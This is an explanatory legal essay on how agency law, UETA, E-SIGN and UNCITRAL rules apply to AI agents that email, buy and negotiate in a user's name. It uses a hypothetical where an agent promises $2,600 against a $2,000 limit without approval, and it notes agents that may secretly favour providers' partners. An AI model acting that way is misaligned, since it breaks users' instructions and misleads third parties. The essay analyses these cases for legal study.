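# Agency law and AI agents that act in a user's name

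## How software comes to act in a user's name

The law of agency governs people who act for others, such as an employee who orders stock for a shop, a broker who sells a house for its owner, or a friend who bids at an auction for someone who can't be there. Under these rules, one person's words can bind another to a contract. Judges in common-law countries developed most of this law case by case for dealings between humans.

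AI agents are programs that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. They now write emails, place orders, book services and bargain over prices, often through the user's accounts and in the user's name. When such a program promises something to a stranger, it may be unclear whether the promise binds the user, who bears the loss if the program exceeded its instructions, and what the stranger should have been told about the program. Agency law is an obvious place to look for answers, but a slightly awkward one, because programmers use "agent" to describe what software does, while lawyers use it for a legal status that carries duties and liabilities. A program does not acquire that status just because its maker calls it an agent.

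### Ways into the user's accounts

A user who wants software to act for them usually lets it use an identity they already have. The simplest way is to give it control of a browser in which they are logged in. When a person signs in to a website, the site stores a small file called a cookie in the browser, which sends it back with every later request. The site treats whoever presents the cookie as the account holder, so software that controls the browser can act as the account holder without knowing the password.

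OpenAI offers this in several forms. An extension for the Chrome browser lets the software work with the user's existing profile, cookies and signed-in session, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. ChatGPT Work instead has a "cloud browser" that runs on a remote machine. Since 25 August 2026, users have been able to type a username and password into a form in the cloud browser, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*. OpenAI says the model never sees them, but the session stays open afterwards on a computer at OpenAI.

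OpenAI's newest product, dots, goes further. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) describes dots as always-on agents, each with its own computer, that work across the apps a user connects and within limits the user sets. In one everyday task from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought has dropped in price, checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that dots can now sign in to websites with a password manager.

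Software mostly connects to email and calendars through delegated access. When a user connects a Gmail account, for example, Google shows a sign-in page and a list of the permissions the software is requesting, such as reading or sending messages. If the user accepts, Google issues the software a token, a string of characters that gives it limited access and that the user can cancel later. Messages the software sends with this token come from the user's own address and look to the recipient like any other email from that person.

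According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, its model Claude can use such a key to send, reply to and forward email, create and delete calendar events, and accept or decline invitations. By default, the user must approve each of these actions. In Auto mode, Claude can take them without approval unless an automated check flags them as risky, and Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply* collected users' reactions when Claude became able to send email in August 2026. One user feared that Claude would reveal costs or another client's intellectual property in a reply to a client. The client would have little reason to think that anyone but the user had written the reply.

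The company that hosts the account can set its own terms. Smith (2026), in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*, quotes a new clause that, from 1 February 2027, requires any tool driven by an AI agent to reach Gmail and Google's other office software through servers that Google runs for the purpose. The clause covers how the tool reaches the account, and gives the recipient of an email no way to know who or what wrote it.

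A stored payment card lets the software spend money as well as write. OpenAI's release notes, *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), introduced ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November. The user saves a card once. Before a dot pays, the user reviews the merchant, the items and the total, and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. Wallet then supplies a substitute card credential, so neither the software nor the merchant receives the real card details. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* surveys several such features. One of them, Amazon's "Buy For Me", passes the user's payment and address details to outside merchants so that the user can buy their goods without leaving Amazon's site.

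A check at payment will catch many wrong purchases but fewer wrong promises, since two parties can make a contract by email days before anyone asks for a card. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) are not very worried about rogue purchases because, they argue, credit limits, identity checks and chargebacks (a bank's reversal of a card payment) already stop or undo most of them. But they also see a gap when software can negotiate and make promises before it reaches checkout.

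Some errands need no account. The July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* gave contacting businesses for quotes through public web forms as a sample task. A business that receives such a form sees whatever name the software typed into it. OpenAI also said there that it designed ChatGPT to ask for confirmation before steps that create a financial or legal commitment. Similarly, to make a phone call, the software needs a line and a synthetic voice, and the person who answers knows only what the voice says. In 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that called a hair salon and asked for an appointment for "a client" without mentioning that it was a machine. Text messages are closer to email. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026) lists a plugin, added in August, that sends them through the Apple Messages app on the user's own Mac.

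### Principal, agent and third party

Agency law deals with three parties. The principal is the person someone else acts for. The agent is the person who agrees to act for the principal, under the principal's control, and who has the power to change the principal's legal position. The third party is the outsider the agent deals with, such as a seller, a landlord or a caterer.

American lawyers usually take their definitions from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and professors, published in 2006. A restatement sets out in numbered sections the rules that its drafters drew from court decisions, with comments and illustrations. It is not a statute, and courts are free to disagree with it. The United States has no single federal agency statute and each state has its own law, but the position paper *Agents Aren't Agents*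 notes that the Restatement has shaped both judicial decisions and state legislation.

Under the definition of agency that Riedl and Desai quote, one person must show assent to another acting "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control", and the other must consent to do so. The resulting relationship is fiduciary, meaning that the agent must put the principal's interests ahead of its own within the scope of the job. Because the definition refers to persons and requires consent on both sides, lawyers dispute whether software can be an agent in this sense. The user, who gives the instructions, is roughly in the principal's position. The provider, the company that makes or runs the software, has no settled role, although Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, think that a court might in some cases treat it as the user's agent.

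Most disputes are about the agent's authority. Actual authority comes from what the principal has communicated to the agent, and includes whatever the agent can reasonably understand the task to require. Riedl and Desai give the example of a principal who asks an agent to send a document by overnight mail, for at most $100, to arrive by 10 a.m., but doesn't name a carrier. An agent that pays $95 for a reliable courier when the post office charges $75 is probably still within its authority, because choosing a carrier is part of the task. An agent that pays $150 exceeds its authority because it has gone over the principal's limit.

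Apparent authority rests on what a third party reasonably believes because of something traceable to the principal. A company that gives an employee the title of vice president of operations, with matching business cards and email signature, may have to honor a large contract that the employee signed against orders, because the third party could see the title but not the orders. Stern and Greenwood give the example of a bar manager who tells a distributor of alcohol-free spirits that she may sign for new products. Strictly speaking, her own word should not be enough, because the distributor's belief has to be traceable to something the bar's owner did, such as making her the manager. This requirement matters for software because a language model can easily produce a confident statement about its own powers that its user never prompted.

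Two further terms apply when an agent has acted without authority. Ratification is the principal's later approval of the act. If the bar's owner learns of the manager's unauthorized order and decides to go ahead with it, the order binds the bar much as if the manager had had permission from the start. Warranty of authority is the agent's implied promise to the third party that it has the authority it claims. If the agent lacks that authority and the third party loses money as a result, the third party can sue the agent for breaking that promise.

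### Maya and the caterer

Suppose Maya tells her AI agent to hire a caterer for at most $2,000. The software finds one, exchanges a few emails, and agrees to pay $2,600 in a message signed "Maya". Maya hasn't seen the message, and the caterer doesn't know about her limit. The caterer, who would spend $1,700 on the job, books it and turns away other work.

The price is $600 above Maya's limit. The caterer expects a profit of $900 and would still have made $300 at her limit. In its default setting, Claude would have shown Maya the email before sending it. In Auto mode it might not have, and an automated check for risky actions could easily pass the email because the price, though too high for Maya, is ordinary for a caterer.

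The same message could instead be signed "Maya's AI assistant", or signed "Alex" with no mention of Maya. The software has made the same mistake each time, but the signature changes what the caterer knows.

| Arrangement | Signature | What the caterer knows about |
|---|---|---|
| Open | "Maya's AI assistant" | Maya and the software |
| Borrowed name | "Maya" | Maya only |
| Hidden user | "Alex" | The software or an invented person, and not Maya |

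Agency law has long classified principals by what the third party knows about them. A principal is disclosed if the third party knows that it exists and who it is, unidentified if the third party knows only that it exists, and undisclosed if the third party doesn't know it exists, so that the agent appears to be acting for itself. Riedl and Desai explain that this matters in trade because a seller wants to judge whether the buyer can pay. If an agent with authority names its principal, the contract is between the seller and the principal, and the agent is not a party to it. If the agent doesn't reveal that it has a principal, the seller can hold the agent to the contract, since the agent is the only other party the seller knew of.

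The open arrangement matches the disclosed principal well enough, if we set aside the question of whether software can be an agent. The hidden-user arrangement matches the undisclosed principal. If "Alex" had written that it was booking for a client but had not named Maya, she would have been an unidentified principal.

A case in which software signs with its user's name fits none of these categories. Maya is not an undisclosed principal, since hers is the only name the caterer has, and the email conceals the go-between instead. The classic doctrine of the undisclosed principal deals with a person the third party had never heard of, who later claims the benefit of a contract or is held to it. A caterer who reads "Maya" at the foot of an email intends to deal with Maya, so the dispute will be over whether the acceptance was hers.

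Most of the access routes above lead software to act in the user's name unless someone takes steps to prevent it. A browser session, a Gmail token and a messaging app all present the software to others as the account holder. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* has a section headed "Dots are an extension of you", which accurately describes what a third party sees through a borrowed account. *Agents Aren't Agents* discusses a similar case, in which a user has the coding tool Cursor update a blog automatically. The paper places this case outside agency because the software does not act in its own name but "ghosts under yours". That reason seems insufficient, since the Restatement's definition depends on assent, control and acting on another's behalf, not on whose name appears on the result. A secretary who signs letters in an employer's name, with permission, is still the employer's agent. Cursor may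 fall outside agency for other reasons.

The arrangements can also be hard to tell apart in real messages, because the caterer sees the sender line as well as the signature. An email signed "Maya's AI assistant" and sent through delegated Gmail access still arrives with Maya's name in the sender line. An email signed "Alex" from the same account would also show her name, so the hidden-user variant assumes a separate address that doesn't identify her. Such addresses may soon be common. Ortiz reports that OpenAI plans to give dots an email address of their own, although the announced purpose is to let users forward messages to them, not to let dots write to strangers.

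## Whether software can be an agent in law

Before a court can decide whether Maya's software had authority to promise $2,600, it has to decide whether software can have authority at all. Under the Restatement, it can't. Comment e to § 1.04, the section that defines a "person", states that "a computer program is not capable of acting as a principal or ..." and that "[a]t present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) calls this the apparent consensus but also lists a fair number of scholars who reject it.

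An instrumentality is a thing that a person uses to change their own legal position. The Restatement gives the example of a dog whose owner has trained it to collect beer from a neighborhood store and pays for the beer later. If the dog makes the trip one day without a command, the owner still owes for the beer. *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* (Seng and Tan, 2021) explains that the owner buys the beer by means of the dog, rather than the dog buying it on the owner's behalf. On this view, when Maya's software writes to a caterer, Maya is writing to the caterer by means of the software.

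### Four requirements that software seems to fail

An agency relationship requires two persons. Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* lists who counts as a person under § 1.04: an individual, a government body, an organization that can hold rights and incur obligations, or any other entity that can do so. A corporation qualifies because a statute gives it those capacities, but no comparable statute does so for software.

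The agent must also consent to act for the principal. Desai and Riedl argue in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) that software cannot have a consensual relationship with a human. People build it and others switch it on without needing its agreement.

An agent owes the principal care, loyalty and obedience to instructions. It must also pass on relevant information and keep the principal's property separate. The law backs these duties with penalties. A disloyal agent, for example, may lose its pay and owe punitive damages. Desai and Riedl point out that the prospect of a penalty does not deter software as it deters a person. Developers train language models with numerical rewards, some of them negative, but Desai and Riedl think it is probably a mistake to treat a negative reward as pain.

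Finally, an agent can be sued, for example by a third party for breach of warranty of authority. Seng and Tan doubt that this could work for a program, because it cannot make a contractual promise of its own. If the caterer sued Maya because the software was hers, she would be both principal and agent. If the caterer sued the company that wrote the software, software developers would in effect become their customers' agents.

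Deborah DeMott, who drafted the Restatement as its sole Reporter, takes this position. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reviews her forthcoming article, *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency*. DeMott describes an AI agent as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user", and as legally the agent of neither. In her view, the program's complexity and its capacity to run unsupervised do not change its legal status. Mik agrees, and adds that legal personality comes from a legislature's decision, not from computing power or passing a Turing test.

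Adrian McCullagh reaches the same conclusion from British, Australian and American law. His abstract, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), treats "AI agent" as a label for what the software does. He argues that the software cannot assent, take on fiduciary duties, hold property or bear responsibility because it lacks legal personality. On this reasoning, the software's failure to meet three of the four requirements seems to follow from its failure to meet the other, legal personality.

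DeMott also warns that borrowing selectively from agency law risks "unmooring legal terminology from the doctrinal specifics" that give it meaning. Agency rules are connected, and one of them charges a principal with notice of facts that the agent knows, if those facts matter to the agent's duties. Suppose the caterer mentions in its third email that it can't guarantee a nut-free kitchen, and the software processes the email and books anyway. If the software is Maya's agent in law, Maya counts as knowing what the caterer said. A lawyer who wanted to say only that the software had "authority" may not have wanted that result. A company with thousands of such programs might count as knowing every material fact that any of them had processed.

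DeMott sees some use in the rule, since it would spare litigants from having to prove what an opaque system contained. Mik is more doubtful because judges developed the rule for human knowledge, and what a neural network "knows" is difficult to extract.

### The case for extending agency law

Scholars who want to extend agency law to software start from the work the software does. Maya gave hers a goal and a budget and left it to choose the caterer and negotiate the terms, as people do with human assistants. Kolt quotes Matthew Scherer's observation that agency law already assumes that agents have intelligence and discretion, and that they sometimes act directly against their instructions. Courts have centuries of practice in deciding what an assistant could reasonably take an instruction to mean, but much less with tools that interpret instructions.

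*A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), by Samir Chopra and Laurence White, gives the fullest version of the argument. In *the law of artificial agents*, Chopra describes the aim as a theory of legal agency "with or without legal personality", which lets the two propose agency for software without first having to establish that software should be a legal person. Their main support is the law on children. At common law, a child can make a contract that binds a parent, even though the child could not make the same contract for itself. Binding someone else therefore requires less legal capacity than binding oneself, so Chopra and White think software could have the capacity to bind others even if it lacks the capacity to bind itself.

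Chopra and White also argue that agency law would distribute losses better than the instrument view. Their scheme, as Seng and Tan report it, divides mistakes into three kinds. In a specification error, the user gives the software the wrong rule. In an induction error, the software uses its discretion to enter a contract that the user objects to. In a malfunction error, a software or hardware fault keeps the user's rules from having their intended effect. Chopra and White apply this scheme to a shopper who bids on eBay through software that eBay operates. The shopper bears the loss from specification errors. The shopper or the seller first bears the loss from the other two, but can then recover it from eBay, which has the most control over the software. They contend that the shopper would be primarily liable for all three under the instrument view.

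Seng and Tan answer that this follows only if eBay's system is a single program. They would divide it into a bidding program for the shopper, an auction program for the seller and a third program with which eBay completes the sale. Each is the instrument of the party it serves, and eBay is responsible for malfunctions because it built and runs all three. That answer is persuasive for an auction site, where both sides have a contract with the platform. It is less helpful in Maya's case, because her caterer has no dealings with the company that runs her software. Chopra and White's categories don't fit it very well either. She gave the right limit, so this was not a specification error. But a language model that exceeds a budget may have no bug that an engineer could find, and it is hard to say whether it malfunctioned or used its discretion badly.

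Scholz (2017), in *Algorithmic Contracts*, makes the narrower proposal that courts treat an algorithm as a "constructive agent" when a company gives it a role in forming contracts like that of a human agent. This means roughly that the algorithm counts as an agent for that purpose whether or not it is one, and the company counts as having authorized or ratified the contract. Scholz thinks this explains why contracts are enforceable even when a black-box algorithm made them, and that it ties the algorithm's conduct more firmly to the company's intent. Because the status covers only contract formation, it brings in fewer of the companion rules that concern DeMott. A skeptic could still ask what the extra step adds, because if the company showed its intention to be bound by using the algorithm, a court could rely on that intention directly.

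Dean Ball, a policy writer and not a lawyer, argues for agency law mostly because common-law judges can adapt the existing law case by case. In Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, an essay he calls speculative, he contends that nobody can design a complete set of rules for AI agents in advance, because nobody can foresee the disputes. Under his "tool-based" version, the user is responsible for what the software does, including crimes it commits on the user's behalf, unless the software wildly exceeds the scope of its job. To determine that scope, a court would look at the user's prompts, the user agreement and perhaps the system prompt, meaning the developer's standing instructions to the model.

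Ball's proposal is closer to DeMott's position than its name suggests, since the software has no rights and its acts are an extension of the user's. The difference lies in the exception, which raises two difficulties. First, the provider writes two of the three documents that define the scope, and the user may never see one of them. Second, a promise of $2,600 on a $2,000 budget clearly breaches instructions but is hardly a wild breach, so Maya would probably have to pay. Ball's rule is harder on users than the law he takes it from. A human assistant who made the same promise would have lacked actual authority, and the caterer would have needed some other ground to hold Maya liable.

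Other scholars use agency law without claiming that it applies to software. Kolt, who calls it an "analytic lens", gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. An agency lawyer would ask which methods the instruction permits, what the software must report back, whether it may delegate to other software and whose interests it serves. These questions are useful even if the software is not legally an agent. Desai and Riedl use agency law to specify harms that engineers should prevent. Neither approach depends on a court accepting that software is an agent, so neither conflicts with the Restatement's position that it is not.

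### How the requirements hold up

The Restatement's drafters supported their comment on computer programs with a single article, Joseph Sommer's *Against Cyber-Law* (2000). According to Powell, Sommer reasoned that a programmed machine owes no duties, can't be sued, has no interests of its own and lacks volition because it only follows its programming. Powell replies that the last point describes automated systems in structured settings, not autonomous systems that handle events nobody planned for. He reads the comment's phrase "at present" as allowing such systems to qualify as agents later, and he would go further and recognize them as persons.

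Powell has a point about the technology. As recently as 2021, Seng and Tan relied on the claim that existing programs could not handle a wide variety of new tasks, which is no longer true of the models behind AI agents. But the Restatement's position rests on the definition in § 1.04, which depends on whether the law lets an entity hold rights and owe duties, and a program does not acquire that capacity by getting better at negotiation. Seng and Tan also say that even a conscious machine could not be a legal agent until the law recognized it as a person. If a statute gave software that capacity, software would fall under "any other entity" in § 1.04 without a change to the section.

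The consent requirement is weaker than it looks as a separate objection to treating software as an agent. Seng and Tan answer the comparison with children by saying that a child must understand enough to agree to the job and carry it out. That test easily separated children from programs in 2021, but a current language model can explain the task, ask sensible questions about it and in some cases refuse it, which is more than many children could do. The Restatement gives a different reason in its own example, where a child who shops online with a parent's permission can be the parent's agent but the computer can't, "because it is not a person". The model's agreement has no legal effect, whereas a human agent who agrees takes on duties and is exposed to claims.

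Chopra and White argued that the courts' insistence on consent had already produced inconsistent results with much simpler machines. Their examples, taken from an earlier article by Leon Wein, concern bailment, the legal relationship in which one person holds another's goods. In *Marsh v. American Locker Co.*, a coin-operated locker supposedly could not "consent" to look after a parcel. In *Bernstein v. Northwestern National Bank*, a night depository supposedly could not accept money on the bank's behalf. Seng and Tan reread both cases and found that the locker company escaped liability because it did not have exclusive control of the locker's contents. They also found that the bank did become a bailee of the bag, and that the court refused to find a debt only because it regarded the deposit as an offer that the bank still had to accept. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court later held that a deposit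 in a night depository could create a debt. On this reading, the machines' inability to consent did not trouble the judges in either case, which leaves Chopra and White with less evidence that the law needs reform.

Software might behave more loyally than people. Desai and Riedl note that a designer can require a program to report information to its user and leave it much less room to disobey than a human agent has. They want developers to train models to be loyal and avoid conflicts of interest, which they say current methods neglect. Even then, the software would owe no legal duty of loyalty, which matters mainly when an agent behaves disloyally. If a human assistant picks Maya's caterer in return for a secret payment, she can sue the assistant to recover the money. If her software favors caterers that pay its provider, she has no claim against the software and must find one against the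 provider. Lee, in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that this kind of influence is built into the product. Developers persistently shape what an AI agent does, out of the user's sight, even as it purports to act for the user. Lee thinks agency law does not yet have the tools to deal with their influence.

Mik infers that an agent must have its own assets because it can be liable. That seems too strong, since a person with no money can be an agent, though that person can be sued and may have money later. Legislatures could put software in a similar position. According to Seng and Tan, the European Parliament proposed a legal status for autonomous robots in 2017, with individual registration and compulsory insurance. Powell describes Shawn Bayern's private route, in which people set up a limited liability company, put software in control of it and then withdraw. The software would then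 control a legal person, at least until the state amended its company law.

Shruti Rajagopalan doubts that personhood of either kind would help much. In the abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), she notes that the law has recognized nonhuman persons for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but always with human officeholders who could be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent may have nobody in that position. If so, a caterer who won a judgment against the software would have no one to enforce it against.

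The critics Kolt quotes think the analogy fails even apart from these requirements. Anthony Bellia wrote in 2001 that the relationship between a user and a bot with "actual authority" would not be recognizable as one between principal and agent. Bayern argues that agency law needlessly complicates the response to unexpected acts by algorithms and adds its own ambiguities. The position paper *Agents Aren't Agents* also stresses the limits of current agency law for this software.

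Simon Chesterman's objection, also in Kolt's notes, seems to me the hardest to answer. A principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority. The agent is supposed to answer for those acts itself, but software cannot. Kolt suggests that agency might be a matter of degree, and that the case for applying agency law grows stronger as software becomes more autonomous. But if Chesterman is right, agency law would leave the largest gap in liability when the software is most autonomous.

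### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A decision from British Columbia often comes up in this debate. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back. A chatbot on the site said that a customer who had already traveled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not accept such requests after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price, applied within a week and got no refund. An Air Canada employee later conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

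In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued, without giving reasons, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers of the Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. Rivers treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation, a tort that covers careless false statements on which someone reasonably relies. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, which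 came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's description of the airline's argument, and the airline is not known to have worked out such a theory. As he reports it, the argument would have covered human staff too, and it would have been weak for them, because companies are regularly held liable for what their employees tell customers. So the case rejects the idea that a company can treat its chatbot as an unrelated party, but Rivers didn't have to decide whether the chatbot was an instrument or an agent, because Air Canada would probably have lost either way. It was also a small-claims decision, which binds no other court, and it concerned a false statement on a company's own website rather than a contract that software had made with an outsider.

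### What depends on the label

Much of what people hope to gain by calling software an agent is available without the label. Maya can be bound through an instrument, as the dog's owner was, and a business that gives customers false information through a chatbot can owe them damages. The software's provider may also be liable for a defective product or a careless design, even if the software is not called an agent.

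Whether software is labelled an agent or an instrument does affect what Maya is taken to know and whose fault matters when the software injures someone. If the law treated a company's program like an employee, the company could be liable for the program's wrongs even if the company itself had not been careless. Seng and Tan explain that if the program is an instrument, the injured person must show that the company was careless in choosing, testing, operating or monitoring it. They think the practical difference is small, because in either case someone must prove that the software went wrong. The difference could be larger for an ordinary user, who can't seriously test a language model and so might not have been careless.

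Whether Maya's software is an agent in law could affect her finances most when it exceeds her $2,000 limit. If it is an agent, its promise of $2,600 exceeds its actual authority, and the caterer must point to something Maya herself did that made its authority seem larger. DeMott would leave some room for that inquiry even with a tool, when a person holds the tool out to others. But if the software is simply Maya's instrument, the caterer can say that Maya sent the email, without addressing authority. Her limit then looks like a private note that the caterer never saw.

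## Treating the machine's act as the user's own

Under the instrument view, the caterer can treat the $2,600 email as Maya's without asking what authority her software had. Lawyers call this attribution, meaning that the law treats a machine's act as its user's. Legislatures have mostly chosen attribution over agency law when writing rules for electronic contracts, and American judges reasoned in much the same way decades earlier.

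The usual early example is the Tenth Circuit's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972). Bockhorst, a Kansas driver, had an accident after letting his car insurance lapse. State Farm's computer later reinstated the policy for a period that included the day of the accident, and the company asked the court to declare that it owed nothing. The judges held State Farm to the policy, reasoning that a computer does what people program it to do and that mistakes by the company's staff had led to the reinstatement. That reasoning is harder to apply to Maya, because nobody wrote an instruction that led to $2,600 and the one instruction she wrote ruled it out.

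### Electronic agents in American statutes

Every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a model statute that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws approved in 1999. The act applies when both sides have agreed to deal electronically, and a court can infer that agreement from an exchange of emails.

Section 2(6) of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means used "independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic ...", in whole or in part, "without review or action by an individual". In their comment, the drafters describe an electronic agent as a tool and hold the person who uses it responsible for the results, because a tool "has no independent volition of its own". Despite the name, they did not have agency law in mind. They thought software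 might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and wrote that courts could then construe the definition to recognize the new capabilities, but they did not explain whether such software would still be a tool.

Maya's software fits the definition if it sends emails without her approval. If she approves each one, she has made the promise herself, so there is little machine action to attribute to her.

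Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with an individual, as Maya's software did with the caterer, and the section doesn't require the individual to know they are dealing with a machine. The drafters wanted to block the argument that there was no contract because no human intended one at the time. They explain in their comment that when people use machines, the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". Section 9, the companion rule on signatures, likewise attributes a purchase order to the person whose computer issued it.

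The law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* finds a weakness in that comment, which seems to assume that whoever programs the machine and whoever uses it want the same thing. That was a fair assumption in 1999, when a carmaker might set up its own system to order parts. But a developer today could program a shopping tool to favor a partner store whose prices are worse for the user. In Maya's case, the provider programmed the AI agent and Maya used it, and neither wanted to pay $2,600 for this job. The comment can explain why she counts as intending to make a contract, but it is less clear why she would count as intending to pay that price.

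Section 14(3) leaves the terms to ordinary contract law, so the answer has to come from there. Courts generally read an acceptance as a reasonable recipient would, whatever its sender privately meant. A caterer who receives an unqualified yes to $2,600 can reasonably treat it as an acceptance.

Congress passed a matching provision in 2000 in the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act, or E-SIGN. Under 15 U.S.C. § 7001(h) (2011), nobody can deny effect to a contract solely because an electronic agent took part in making it, as long as the electronic agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The subsection doesn't explain when an action is legally attributable. Maya's lawyer could argue that a promise above her limit is not, and the caterer's lawyer could reply that the promise came from her own tool.

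States may replace E-SIGN's general rules with UETA, so the proviso matters most in New York, whose own electronic-signature law does not expressly provide for electronic agents. Proskauer suggests that a New York court might apply E-SIGN or look to UETA for guidance.

Another law firm, Gamma Law, expects courts to rely mainly on what it calls "functional attribution", according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, but They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes*. If a digital wallet run by AI makes a payment under delegated authority, the law would probably treat the payment as the user's own. But this would not settle the dispute between Maya and her caterer, who would be arguing about whether the AI had that authority.

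### Whose errors the statute forgives

UETA's rule on errors, § 10(2), seems at first to help Maya. Suppose she orders through a caterer's automated website and types 200 portions when she means 20. If the site gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error, she can get out of the order. To do so, she must promptly tell the caterer about the error and that she didn't mean to be bound, take reasonable steps to return anything she received, and not have used or benefited from it. The caterer can't remove this right in its terms of service, but it can avoid the problem by adding a confirmation screen, as the drafters hoped businesses would.

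Stern and Greenwood read the rule more broadly. They say a customer can reverse a purchase that the customer's own shopping software got wrong, such as 100 self-heating mugs instead of one, if the software offered no way to prevent or correct the error. They add that the provider can't disclaim this right. The Future of Privacy Forum takes a similar view and says the right exists even if the user made the error.

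Section 10(2) of the statute, however, covers only an error "made by the individual" while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. Maya gave the correct limit, and the caterer wrote her own emails, so Maya made no error and there was no electronic agent on the other side. According to the drafters' comment, an error caused by the electronic agent is a "system error", and the parties must turn to any security procedure they had agreed on or to the general law of mistake.

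Treating the software as the provider's electronic agent, which Maya dealt with when she typed her instructions, would not save the broad reading. She would still have made no error. Section 10(2) would also require her to notify the provider, although the contract she needs to escape is with the caterer.

The broad reading also fits poorly with the drafters' aim of giving the party that uses an electronic agent a reason to build in safeguards. If Maya could cancel because her own software had no confirmation step, the caterer would lose the job over a design choice the caterer had no part in. Stern and Greenwood's advice to let users review purchases is still good, because review will prevent many disputes, and a user who sees an error and leaves it alone has arguably ratified the purchase. They acknowledge that the rules on errors are largely untested, but the narrow reading is considerably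 stronger on the present wording.

State versions can differ. *Effect of change or error* in the Nevada Revised Statutes omits the words "by the individual", so an error by Maya's software might qualify there. But the error must still arise in dealing with another person's electronic agent, so the provision would help her only if the caterer used one too. The Virginia Code is more generous in its separate statute on transactions in software and other computer information. When two electronic agents make a contract, a court "may grant appropriate relief" if their operations resulted from fraud, "electronic mistake, or the like". A legislature could write a similar rule for contracts generally, but UETA's drafters left such errors to the law of mistake.

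### The UN's model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. Like UETA, it has no legal force until a legislature enacts it. It addresses modern software more directly than UETA does, expressly covering systems that operate in a "non-deterministic manner", meaning that the same input may produce different outputs.

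Article 7 first applies any attribution procedure the parties have agreed on, for example in the rules of a trading platform. Otherwise it attributes an action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", and a court can't refuse to do so solely because the outcome was unexpected. The accompanying guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) lists factors for identifying that person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters and who benefited from the action. The user doesn't have to know about each step, and a court doesn't have to establish what the user was thinking.

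Article 7 would almost certainly attribute the email to Maya, because she deployed the software, set its budget and would have received the food. Her provider has more control over how the model works, which weighs somewhat against attributing the email to her, but the provider wasn't trying to hire a caterer.

Attribution under Article 7 is only a first step. The guide describes it as finding the person "behind" the output, not the system itself. Other law then determines whether there is a contract and who is liable for what. Agency law can also apply. If Maya had used the software to arrange a lunch for her employer, the arrangement would be attributed to Maya under Article 7, and agency law would determine whether she had bound the employer.

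Article 8 adds some protection for users, but only in countries that choose to include it. The other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it. Some of those who worked on the text thought a special rule unnecessary and even undesirable, because it might interfere with existing contract law.

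Maya would struggle with both. The first condition is objective, so her surprise is not enough. During the drafting, participants described an unexpected action as one that would have led the user to refuse the contract or accept it only on "fundamentally different" terms, and a court could disagree that $600 on a $2,000 budget meets that standard. UNCITRAL also treats information about how the system works as relevant, although an ordinary user may not understand it well enough for it to be decisive. A provider's warning that its automatic mode can miss risky actions would therefore count against her to some extent.

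The second condition is even harder for Maya to meet. The caterer saw an ordinary price and didn't know about the limit. If an earlier email had told her "the budget is $2,000", she would have had reason to question the later acceptance. The agent's use of Maya's name adds to the difficulty. A caterer who thinks Maya wrote the email will naturally assume that Maya expected what it said, though she might suspect a mistake if she knew she was writing to software.

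### European proposals

The European Law Institute, which develops proposals for European law, adopted rules for consumers in April 2025. *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) calls AI-driven applications for consumer transactions "digital assistants". The rules cover both the contracts a consumer makes through an assistant and the contract under which the consumer gets the assistant. Covering the contract for the assistant itself is important for someone like Maya, because UNCITRAL left the relationship between user and provider out of its model law.

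Neither text seems likely to become national law quickly. In *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, a working draft prepared with UNCITRAL, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) write that legislation will probably take time and that legislators have other priorities. They therefore offer terms that businesses can put into their own contracts in the meantime.

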